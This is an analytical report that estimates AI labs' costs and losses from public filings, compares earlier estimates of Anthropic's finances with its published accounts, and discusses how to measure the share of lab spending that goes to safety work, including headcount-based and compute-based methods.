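The best estimate is $12.6 billion. The popular figure of $11.5 billion is fairly close because its two errors partly offset each other. But Microsoft's accountants may have used a share other than 32.5%, because Microsoft invested in a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, whose owners can agree to divide profits and losses differently from their stakes.

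A loss of $12.6 billion is also a poor guide to OpenAI's spending. OpenAI's costs for 2025 were $34 billion, according to its leaked audited accounts. If it earned a quarter of the year's revenue in those three months, it would have needed costs of almost $16 billion, nearly half the year's total, to lose $12.6 billion from running the business. More probably, much of the loss came from revaluations like those of Anthropic's notes, which the equity method picks up because it records a share of the net loss.

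The method can also fail when losses grow too large, because an investor normally stops recording them once the book value of its investment reaches zero. Windows Central quotes Microsoft's report that it had paid OpenAI $11.6 billion of a promised $13 billion by September 2025. Microsoft recorded $4.7 billion of "other" expense in the year to June, most of it equity-method losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*. If nearly all of that expense came from OpenAI, losses over the five quarters to September had used up almost $9 billion of the investment.

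### Why the division fails after the restructuring

In the quarter to December 2025, OpenAI added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income. Dividing that by Microsoft's 27% stake would imply that OpenAI made a profit of $28 billion in three months, more than twice its revenue for the year.

The explanation is a dilution gain. Suppose an investor owns half of a company with net assets of $100 million and records its stake at $50 million. The company sells new shares to other people for $100 million, and the investor's stake falls to 40%. Its share of the company's net assets, now $200 million, is $80 million. The investor records a $30 million gain, although the company has earned nothing.

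Microsoft named the dilution gain from OpenAI's restructuring as one reason for its higher tax rate in the nine months to March 2026. To find OpenAI's loss in the December quarter, an outsider would need the size of that gain before tax:

OpenAI's loss = (dilution gain − net gain Microsoft recorded) ÷ Microsoft's share

Microsoft's share of OpenAI also keeps changing. Game Industry Library (2026) put it at about 27% "as-converted", which counts investments that can turn into shares as if they already had. If the investors in OpenAI's March 2026 round received a seventh of the company and Microsoft bought nothing, Microsoft's share fell to about 23%. Dividing by 27% would then understate OpenAI's loss by 14%.

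### What SpaceX's AI segment shows about xAI

SpaceX owns xAI, which owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX's AI segment includes xAI, X and the company's data centres. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its 2026 prospectus, gives the segment's costs in more detail than Alphabet or Meta gives for its lab.

| AI segment, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
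| Revenue | 2,961 | 2,620 | 3,201 | 818 |
| Cost of revenue | 1,655 | 1,687 | 2,178 | 456 |
| Research and development | 186 | 1,176 | 5,064 | 2,379 |
| Selling, general and administrative | 1,081 | 1,105 | 1,827 | 463 |
| Restructuring and impairment | 4,012 | 213 | 487 | −11 |
| Operating loss | 3,973 | 1,561 | 6,355 | 2,469 |

The early columns mostly cover X. Almost all revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X's advertising, subscriptions and data licences. The largest cost in 2023 was a $3.8 billion write-down of the Twitter brand, and the 2025 restructuring charge came mainly from settlements with former Twitter employees.

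Research expense is the easiest cost to divide between xAI and X. The segment's research expense was only $186 million in 2023, and xAI released its first Grok model in November of that year. If X's own development work cost no more than that in 2025, xAI's research cost at least $4.9 billion that year. xAI's total operating costs were at most $9.1 billion, which is the segment's total excluding restructuring and assumes X cost nothing to run. If X cost about $2.7 billion to run, as it did in 2023, xAI cost about $6.3 billion.

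SpaceX's explanation of the increase in research expense also puts limits on research compute. In 2025 chip depreciation rose by $1,673 million, infrastructure and cloud computing by $1,440 million, and staff and shared overheads by $775 million. The three items add up to the full $3,888 million increase. Research compute must therefore have cost at least the increase in its own two items, and at most the total minus the increase in staff and overheads:

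lower limit: 1,673 + 1,440 = $3.1 billion

upper limit: 5,064 − 775 = $4.3 billion

Compute was therefore between 61% and 85% of the segment's research expense. The real cost was somewhat higher, because the operating loss excludes interest on money SpaceX borrowed for chips.

### When xAI's computers began to earn rent

SpaceX's AI segment became a worse guide to xAI in May 2026, when SpaceX began renting computing capacity to Anthropic. The segment's revenue reached $2.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). A buyer that SpaceX called "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of the whole group's $7.8 billion in revenue. That is $1.5 billion, equal to about 60% of the AI segment's revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* concluded that the buyer was probably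 Anthropic. The amount is plausible because Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June, according to a prospectus passage quoted in *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026).

The segment's operating loss was $1.26 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026), about half the previous quarter's. But its costs (revenue plus operating loss) rose from $3.29 billion to $3.82 billion, so an outsider who looked only at the loss might have wrongly concluded that xAI was cutting back.

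Some of the $3.82 billion went toward machines that Anthropic was using. Subtracting Anthropic's rent from that figure would remove too much, because the rent presumably includes a profit for SpaceX. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* described the rented machines as "dormant capacity". If that is right, SpaceX may previously have counted their depreciation as research. Moving that depreciation to cost of revenue would then reduce xAI's reported research expense without reducing the number of chips its researchers have.

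By the third quarter the segment's revenue was $7.6 billion, most of it from renting out computing capacity (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). That total also included revenue from Cursor, a newly acquired coding tool (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). January to March 2026 is therefore the last quarter in which the segment's costs give a reasonably tight upper limit on xAI's spending.

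### Capital expenditure is a poor substitute

Capital expenditure is a poor measure of a lab's budget, although it is easy to find and headlines often treat it as AI spending. SpaceX's group capital expenditure in 2025 was $20.7 billion, about four times its AI segment's research expense. The AI segment's own capital expenditure, $12.7 billion, was still two and a half times that expense, partly because it includes the full price of chips that will last for several years.

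The error grows when a company builds capacity for customers. SpaceX's AI segment spent $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $15.8 billion in the second, according to ICT Business, and $16.4 billion in the third, for a total of about $40 billion in nine months. Sriram reported that Anthropic, Google and the AI developer Reflection AI were renting some of the capacity, so adding the $40 billion to Anthropic's rent would count some machines twice.

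Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. That is three times the full-year 2025 cost of the line in its accounts that includes DeepMind's research. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the same quarter, and many of the new machines go to serving customers such as Anthropic.

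Capital expenditure can also leave out some of a lab's computing, because it excludes ordinary cloud rent, such as Google's payments to SpaceX. Meta (2025) said it planned to use outside cloud providers as well as build its own infrastructure. Companies also define capital expenditure differently. Meta's forecast of $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026 includes principal payments on finance leases, which some other companies report separately.

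### Bounds for each lab

The table shows a different cost or loss for each lab, because no common measure can be worked out from the accounts. Its rows shouldn't be added together or used to rank the labs.

| Lab and period | Measure | Lower, $bn | Assumption | Upper, $bn | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Shared AI research, without serving users | 5.9 | Other costs on Alphabet's line rose by no more than AI research cost in 2024 | 16.6 | The line has no other costs and includes all the lab's research |
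| Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2026 | All expenses, from Meta's forecast | 0 | Meta publishes no minimum for the lab | 166.6 | Meta spends on nothing else except legal charges |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, one year with its end-2025 chips | Compute only, from Epoch AI's chip estimate | 3.6 | 606,000 H100-equivalents at $0.67 an hour | 13.3 | 1.64 million at $0.93 an hour |
| OpenAI, July–September 2025 | Net loss, from Microsoft's accounts | 12.6 | Microsoft's share was 32.5% | 15.2 | Its share had already fallen to 27% |
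| xAI, 2025 | Operating costs | 4.9 | X's development work cost no more than in 2023 | 9.1 | X cost nothing to run |
| xAI, January–March 2026 | Operating costs | 2.3 | X's development work cost no more than in 2023 | 3.3 | X cost nothing to run |

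## Checking earlier estimates against Anthropic's published accounts

Journalists and analysts published many estimates of Anthropic's revenue and costs before October 2026. Its filings now give the actual figures, so we can see how far off the estimates were.

### Revenue, compute and operating loss since 2023

Most companies going public in the US must provide three years of audited income statements. An "emerging growth company" may provide two, but Anthropic did not check the box for that status on the cover of its prospectus, so the three full years in the table are audited. The quarters are not, because auditors usually check only full years. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and "about" marks a rougher calculation.

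| Period | Revenue | Compute | Operating expenses | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under 0.1 | 0.43 | about 0.7 | about −0.6 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | about 2.4 | about 3.3 | about −2.9 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | 12.65 | −8.06 |
| January–March 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| April–June 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| July–September 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 4.5 | −3.1 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.05 | 2.95 | 4.9 | −2.8 |
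| January–March 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 6.39 | −1.67 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 10.59 | 0.97 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 17.52 | −0.57 |

The 2025 revenue comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and that year's compute and operating expenses come from Business Standard. Mint also reported that revenue grew by 1,089% in 2025, which puts 2024 revenue at $386 million ($4.59 billion ÷ 11.89). According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), revenue for 2023 to 2025 totaled $5.0 billion, so 2023 revenue was less than $0.1 billion.

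The operating loss for 2024 is the net loss of $8.3 billion minus a revaluation of $5.4 billion. Interest income would make the actual loss slightly larger. The 2023 loss is what remains of the $12.3 billion total for 2023 to June 2026, given earlier, after subtracting the later years. A second calculation supports it. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's accumulated deficit, the sum of all its past losses, was $132.9 billion in June 2026, of which $113.2 billion came from revaluations. Subtracting the later years leaves about $0.8 billion of losses other than revaluations for 2021 to 2023 combined.

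Most of the quarterly figures come from subtracting one published total from another. The exceptions include compute in the second quarter of 2026, which comes from a ratio that Tom's Hardware took from the prospectus:

compute = revenue ÷ revenue per dollar of compute

11.56 ÷ 2.08 = 5.56

This agrees with Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), which put compute at 48% of sales that quarter.

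Anthropic's operating expenses more than doubled in the third quarter of 2025, while its compute spending rose by less than 50%. The likely reason is the $1.5 billion settlement with authors that Anthropic agreed to in September.

### The $80.7 billion net loss

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue alongside an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's operating expenses for those six months were $17 billion, not the $97 billion a reader would get by adding the loss to the revenue.

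Most of the difference comes from convertible notes. Suppose Larch is worth $1 billion and borrows $10 million with a note that the lender can swap for 1% of Larch's shares. A year later Larch is worth $3 billion, so the note is worth about $30 million. Larch records a loss of $20 million, although it has paid out no cash. If its value then fell to $2 billion, Larch would record a gain of $10 million, regardless of how much it was spending on chips.

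Anthropic's revaluation charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The table breaks down the 2026 losses.

| $ billion | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| Revaluation of notes and similar instruments | 72.39 | 21.94 | 94.32 |
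| Other items, net | 7.67 | 0.79 | 8.46 |
| Net loss | 80.75 | 23.29 | 104.04 |

The operating loss was less than 1% of the net loss in the first half. The other items include a $10.4 billion expense over the nine months, which CNN Chile linked mainly to how Anthropic recorded its financing deals with partners. Income of about $1.9 billion, presumably mostly interest, offset part of that expense.

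The revaluation matters to shareholders because the noteholders will receive shares worth far more than they paid. But it can make the net loss move in the opposite direction from spending. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's net loss fell 65%, from $66.3 billion to $23.3 billion, while its operating expenses rose 66%.

The revaluation made up 94% of the third-quarter net loss. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes that net loss largely to computing costs. Those costs helped turn an operating profit into an operating loss, but the operating loss was only $0.57 billion.

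### Whether third-quarter compute cost $10 billion or $5 billion

In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Epoch AI's Josh You put Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion. *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, gave nearly $9 billion for the first half and "an additional US$5 billion" for the third quarter. Readers could easily mistake the $5 billion for the quarter's total.

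The published totals settle the question. Compute cost $18.81 billion in nine months and $8.95 billion in the first six:

18.81 − 8.95 = 9.86

Epoch's figure is therefore right. The $5 billion is the part of the $9.86 billion that Anthropic bought through short-term commitments, as The Tribune reported. It can't be in addition to the $9.86 billion, because the nine-month total would then be $23.8 billion.

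Anthropic's bill rose by $4.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, less than the $5 billion attributed to short-term capacity. Without that capacity, the third-quarter bill would have been $4.86 billion, below the $5.56 billion Anthropic spent in the second quarter. Anthropic was therefore probably using some short-term capacity before July, which would fit its statement that it expected such use to "continue to increase".

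Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) made a different mistake with the same filing, reporting that nine-month compute costs had risen to $14.4 billion when they had risen by $14.4 billion. Using that figure as the total would underestimate compute costs by 23%.

### What people had estimated

The estimates in the next table came from several kinds of evidence. OSNews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the journalist Ed Zitron compared Anthropic's Amazon bills with revenue he estimated from earlier reporting. Epoch AI used a leaked projection from December 2025, with revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Together these imply spending of $9.7 billion. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs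 more than talent in AI* (2026) repeated that total in April, along with Epoch's $6.8 billion figure for compute.

In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1: Reconstructed From the Record* (2026) collected press reports on early 2026. The second-quarter figures are Anthropic's forecast, discussed earlier. Bloomberg's October report of third-quarter revenue was relayed by thezvi.

| Quantity | Date and source of estimate | Estimate, $bn | Published, $bn | Error |
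|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January–September 2025 | October 2025, Zitron | 2.55 | 2.545 | 0% |
| Revenue, 2025 | December 2025, leaked projection | 4.5 | 4.59 | −2% |
| Compute, 2025 | By April 2026, Epoch AI | 6.8 | 7.33 | −7% |
| Operating expenses, 2025 | By April 2026, Epoch AI | 9.7 | 12.65 | −23% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | By June 2026, press reports | 4.8 | 4.73 | +2% |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | By June 2026, company forecast | 10.9 | 11.56 | −6% |
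| Operating expenses, second quarter of 2026 | By June 2026, company forecast | 10.3 | 10.6 | −2% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | October 2026, Bloomberg | 16.8 | 16.96 | −1% |

Revenue estimates for periods that had ended, or nearly ended, were within 2% of the published figures. These are good results, but they mostly test whether the leaks behind the estimates were genuine. Someone without access to Anthropic's investors or documents could not have produced most of them.

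Profit estimates were less accurate. Bloomberg's third-quarter report gave an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $1.85 billion. Anthropic later reported $2.5 billion, so the estimate was 26% too low, although the costs it implied were only 3% too high.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that Anthropic spent $2.8 billion more than it took in during 2024. That figure is close to the operating loss of about $2.9 billion, but the table omits it because Semafor may have meant cash burn.

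### Why the 2025 expenses were 23% too low

Epoch's total for 2025 missed almost $3 billion of expenses, but the leaked projection behind it may have been fairly accurate. Companies often leave stock-based compensation and one-off legal costs out of the EBITDA figures they give investors. Subtracting about $1.2 billion of stock-based compensation and the $1.5 billion settlement from the published total gives:

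12.65 − 1.2 − 1.5 = 9.95

The leaked projection is then only 3% too low. We can't be sure that it excluded both items, and it would also have excluded depreciation, whose 2025 amount is unknown. But the projection dates from the last month of the year, so a difference in definitions explains the gap better than a bad forecast does.

The missing expenses also made compute's share of spending too high. Compute was 70% of Anthropic's 2025 spending in Epoch's figures but 58% in the published accounts, even though the compute bill was larger than Epoch had estimated. Using Epoch's $9.7 billion total to estimate safety's share of all spending would overstate it for the same reason.

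### Run rates are not revenue

Some apparent errors come from comparing a run rate, or annualised revenue, with a year's actual revenue. At a fast-growing company, the run rate is far above the revenue of the past 12 months. In early 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave figures of $100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026). The article called these figures revenue, but the last two match year-end run rates and are close to or more than double Anthropic's actual revenue in those years. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) described Anthropic's run rate as growing from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025.

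If revenue grows at a steady rate, an outsider can convert a run rate into a year's revenue. Here g is the number of times the run rate multiplied during the year:

revenue = year-end run rate × (1 − 1/g) ÷ ln g

2024: 1 × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10 = $0.39 billion

2025: 9 × (1 − 1/9) ÷ ln 9 = $3.64 billion

The 2024 result is within about 1% of the published figure, but the 2025 result is 21% too low. Revenue growth slowed during 2025, from 109% in the second quarter to 76% in the third and 48% in the fourth, so Anthropic earned more in the middle of the year than the formula assumes. Anyone with several run rates from the same year should average them instead of relying on the last one.

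The same confusion can affect revenue per employee. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a May 2026 estimate of roughly $14 million for Anthropic, while the figure in Anthropic's filing is $6.6 million, based on the past 12 months' revenue. Dividing the September run rate of $71 billion by 5,300 employees gives $13.4 million, so Epoch's estimate is reasonable if it uses run rate, as it probably does.

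### Forecasts of growth

Forecasts for 2026 were much too low. In December 2025, Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* relayed a report that Anthropic expected to double or nearly triple its annual revenue to about $26 billion in 2026. The forecast must have meant run rate, because $26 billion is nearly triple the $9 billion run rate but almost six times 2025 revenue. The run rate reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, so the forecast was at least 68% too low.

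Extending the past trend worked better. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing 10 times a year, or at a rate of 7 times a year since July 2025. Starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025, these rates give $61 billion and $46 billion for the end of October, 24% and 44% too low. Epoch had called such extrapolation aggressive, since growth usually slows as companies get larger. Growth did slow in the third quarter, but only after revenue had more than doubled in each of the two previous quarters.

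Anthropic also made its first operating profit earlier than expected. Semafor reported in December 2025 that the company was on course to break even in two years, but it did so six months later. It lost money again in the following quarter.

### Supplier bills, contracts and chip counts

Zitron put Anthropic's spending on Amazon's services from January to September 2025 at $2.66 billion. This was more than Anthropic's revenue, and he presented it as evidence that compute cost much more than people thought. He was right, as total compute spending for those nine months was about $4.38 billion, or 172% of revenue. His figure covered 61% of that total because it left out Google and other suppliers.

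He also argued that the gap between revenue and cloud bills would widen as Anthropic grew. It did for the rest of 2025, when compute costs exceeded revenue by $0.67 billion in the third quarter and $0.90 billion in the fourth. But in the first quarter of 2026, revenue exceeded compute costs by $1.3 billion. A supplier's bill can give a good minimum for past spending, but it may not show how costs and revenue will change.

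Estimates based on contracts had a similar record. In July 2026, capefearadvisors had already found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month. Three months of those payments come to $3.75 billion, or 38% of the third-quarter compute bill. Outsiders also added up contracts accurately. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September *The Information* counted $517 billion of compute deals. The draft prospectus had $518 billion. The large errors came from turning such totals into yearly spending.

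The chip-counting method is the least dependent on leaked accounts. With Epoch's average of about 564,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic in 2025, the estimated compute bill depends heavily on the price per hour:

| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Estimated compute, 2025 | Published | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.45 | $7.2 billion | $7.33 billion | −2% |
| $2.00 | $9.9 billion | $7.33 billion | +35% |

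The good result at $1.45 partly reflects hindsight, since the same price gave an estimate 30% too low for OpenAI. Epoch's 90% range for Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 is also wide, from 29% below its central estimate to 45% above. The method is precise enough to distinguish a $7 billion bill from a $20 billion one, but not from a $9 billion one.

### Whether the same methods work for OpenAI

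Leaked figures for a completed year are probably about as reliable for OpenAI as they were for Anthropic. OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2025 was $16.3 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that its compute spending would triple to $50 billion in 2026, which implies $16.7 billion for 2025. The two figures differ by about 2%. However, both may come from the same internal accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Anthropic's filing.

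Estimates based on chip counts may be more accurate for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI disclosed its own power use, while Epoch had to rely on a rival's memo for Anthropic's. But Anthropic's price per chip-hour can't be used for OpenAI, because Anthropic's published compute bill implies $1.48 per H100-equivalent hour and OpenAI's reported spending implies $2.07.

Anthropic's ratio of compute to revenue doesn't carry over to OpenAI either, partly because the two companies account differently for sales through cloud partners. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from such sales as its own, according to Epoch AI.

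The forecast errors carry over even less well from Anthropic to OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate reached more than three times its December forecast, while OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue rose by only about a sixth between February and December. OpenAI's larger error was in its costs, which rose by about 45% over the same months. Correcting an OpenAI forecast with Anthropic's record would add far too much revenue and would not account for the extra spending.

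## Whether safety's share of staff equals its share of spending

The labs' accounts don't list safety spending, but outsiders can find many safety researchers by name. They can therefore try to estimate the spending by multiplying a lab's budget by the share of its staff who work on safety. If 10% of a lab's employees work on safety and the lab spends $10 billion a year, the estimate is $1 billion.

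Safety's share of staff can stand in for its share of spending only if safety staff cost as much as the average employee, use as much compute per person, and do work that outsiders can separate from everyone else's. The compute condition is the hardest to meet. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had operating expenses of $17 billion and roughly 3,260 employees, which is an annual rate of $10.4 million per employee. An estimate based on staff share assigns that amount to every safety researcher, including an equal part of the spending on chips that serve customers and of the fees that cloud partners keep.

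### Separate terms for people and compute

A better estimate treats people and compute separately:

safety's share of spending = a·h·p + b·k

- a is staff's share of the budget
- h is safety's share of staff
- p is the average cost of a safety employee divided by the average cost of all employees
- b is research compute's share of the budget
- k is safety's share of research compute

Suppose a lab has N employees and a budget of B. The average employee costs aB ÷ N. The lab has hN safety employees, each costing p times the average, so together they cost a·h·p·B. Safety's compute costs b·k·B. Adding the two costs and dividing by B gives the formula.

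Here is an illustrative example, with a = 0.30, h = 0.10, p = 1, b = 0.45 and k = 0.06:

0.30 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.06 = 0.030 + 0.027 = 5.7%

The shortcut would give 10%, which is 75% too high.

| Change to the example | Safety's share of spending |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| Safety staff cost twice the average | 8.7% |
| Safety's share of staff doubles to 20% | 8.7% |
| Safety's share of research compute doubles to 12% | 8.4% |

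The direction of the pay error is hard to guess. Researchers probably earn more than the average employee, since the average includes office and support staff, but counting junior fellows on temporary contracts would lower p.

The formula suits the narrow definition of safety, but under the broad one it misses the compute that runs safeguards while customers use the models. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety's share of research compute also leaves out safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous requests and answers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). An estimate using the broad definition should add a third term for safeguards' share of serving costs. If serving took 15% of the budget and safeguards took 5% of that, the term would add 0.75 percentage points.

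### When the shortcut would be right

The shortcut is right when the formula's result equals h:

h = a·h·p + b·k

k ÷ h = (1 − a·p) ÷ b

In the illustrative example, the right-hand side is 0.70 ÷ 0.45, or 1.56, so safety would need 15.6% of research compute for its share of spending to match its 10% share of staff. With 10% of both staff and research compute, safety would take only 7.5% of the budget, because a quarter of the budget goes to other things, like serving users and sales.

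Larch happens to meet the condition. It spends $120 million, including $45 million on staff and $25 million on research compute. Its narrow safety work costs $4 million, of which $2.5 million is compute and $1.5 million can be treated as pay. If its safety staff earn the average, they make up 3.3% of employees. Safety's share of spending is also 3.3%. The two match only because safety's share of research compute is 10%, three times its share of staff.

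At Anthropic, staff made up about 17% of operating expenses in the first half of 2026, and research compute about 35%. If safety staff were paid the same as other staff, safety's share of research compute would have to be about 2.4 times its share of staff for its shares of staff and spending to be equal.

### Published counts of safety staff

A public count from March 2026 covers all three of the largest labs. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, produced the figures, and Olson (2026) reported them in a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's version of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. It counted 119 of them at Anthropic.

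Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It defined safety broadly, to include alignment, security and the prevention of harm to users' mental health. It also counted people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws. Many bug bounty participants are not employees, so the safety count could include people who are not in the staff total.

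OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered another number. Their objection is plausible, since some safety staff have no public profile, but the labs have an interest in a higher figure.

The column has no separate count for OpenAI or DeepMind. Mentat, a website that summarised it, gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those numbers are right, subtraction leaves about 50 for DeepMind.

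| March 2026 | Safety staff | All staff | Safety's share | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 | about 4,500 | 4.4% | Safety count from a second-hand summary |
| Anthropic | 119 | about 3,100 | 3.8% | All staff estimated from other dates |
| Google DeepMind | about 50 | about 4,000 | about 1% | Safety count found by subtraction |
| Four labs | 373 | over 11,000 | under 3.4% | Counts from public profiles |

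OpenAI's total comes from Tetley (2026), who cited the *Financial Times*, and DeepMind's comes from Olson's column. Anthropic's total uses the same steady-growth assumption as the earlier estimate of its staff bill.

Both counts need to be from the same date. Dividing Anthropic's 119 safety staff in March by its 5,300 employees in September would give 2.2%, as though safety's share had nearly halved. According to Tetley, OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. Dividing a safety count of 200 by that figure gives 2.5%, but this would be the same mistake, because nobody has published a safety count for that date.

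At face value, safety's 6% share of Anthropic's research compute is about 1.6 times its 3.8% share of staff. That is below the 2.4 times needed, so the shortcut would overstate safety's share of Anthropic's spending. The comparison is rough because it defines safety more broadly for staff than for compute, and because the staff count is from March while the compute figure is from a sample week in July.

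The ratio of 1.6 also doesn't mean that safety researchers use more compute than other researchers. Anthropic's total staff includes salespeople and lawyers, who need little or no research compute, so almost any research team would have a larger share of compute than of staff.

### Safety work outside safety teams

Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". If so, an estimator should count time instead of job titles. Under the broad definition, a security engineer who spends a quarter of the week protecting models from theft would count as 0.25 of a safety employee.

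If each of the roughly 3,000 Anthropic employees outside Glass.ai's count spent 4% of their time on safety, or about an hour and a half a week, they would add the equivalent of another 119 people and double the count. But safety's share of Anthropic's spending would rise by less than one percentage point, because staff are a small part of the budget.

Some work takes few people but a lot of compute. According to Olson, one person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Training a model to follow such a document can take far more compute than one writer's salary would buy. But much of that cost would fall outside both definitions of safety, as would the cost of other training in following instructions.

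### Product work inside safety teams

Some people with safety titles do work that a lab would pay for anyway. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include other labs that train their own models on Claude's answers. An employee who finds someone using Claude to write malware is doing safety work under the broad definition. The same employee might also stop a competitor from copying Claude, which is mostly ordinary protection of the business.

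Full access to a lab's records wouldn't remove the need for such judgements. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its chip-hours and type of work. They still need a separate supplement on how to tell capabilities research from other research. They expect extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be as large as all of a lab's safety compute.

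### Teams that close or change their names

In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised 20% of the company's computing power for safety research. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. A count of the team's members would have fallen to zero whether the remaining researchers had left the company or moved to other safety work.

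Suppose a lab dissolves a safety team of 25 people. Ten leave the company, nine continue their research elsewhere in it, and six move to product work. The lab has lost 16 safety researchers, not 25, and the only way to find that out is to track where each person went.

A lab could also report a higher safety headcount without hiring anyone, by renaming its content moderation team "AI safety." Even an accurate name may not settle which definition applies. For example, Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team could fall under the narrow definition because it does research, or the broad one because of its subject. Headcounts also don't reflect seniority. The resignation of the team's head, Mrinank Sharma, in February 2026 changes the count by one, though losing a leader may matter a great deal for the team's work.

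### AI agents that no headcount records

Anthropic's 30,000 AI agents outnumbered its employees by more than six to one in August 2026. They aren't counted in h, and they receive no pay. The cost of their research is compute, so it belongs in the formula's second term. An estimator who excludes a lab's internal use of its models from research compute would also exclude the cost of the agents' safety research.

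According to Mint, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If AI had increased everyone's output by the same factor, safety's share of the work would still match its share of staff. But safety may have gained more than other research. Soni reported that safety accounted for 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI, twice its share of all research compute.

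Monitoring these agents also takes much more computing than staff. Anthropic's automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks each week, and only about 50 of them go to a human reviewer, IT之家 reported. If each review took an hour, these reviews would need little more than one full-time employee. A headcount would not include the computing needed to check the agents' actions, which numbered more than a billion in August.

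### The case for headcount

Despite these problems, headcount is useful because an outsider can estimate it without the lab's cooperation, while only the lab knows how it divides its compute. It also works for Google DeepMind, whose budget Alphabet does not report separately.

Some safety research also depends more on human expertise than on computing power, as Anthropic pointed out when it published its compute figures (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). A team studying a small model in detail could do important work while spending little on compute, so judging it by its spending would undervalue it.

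A simple model shows how much this could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers and compute limit each other, because ideas need experiments and experiments need ideas. He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling only the labour would raise progress by 46%, and doubling only the compute would raise it by 37%. With the illustrative lab's 10% of staff and 6% of research compute, the equation gives:

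0.10^0.55 × 0.06^0.45 = 7.9%

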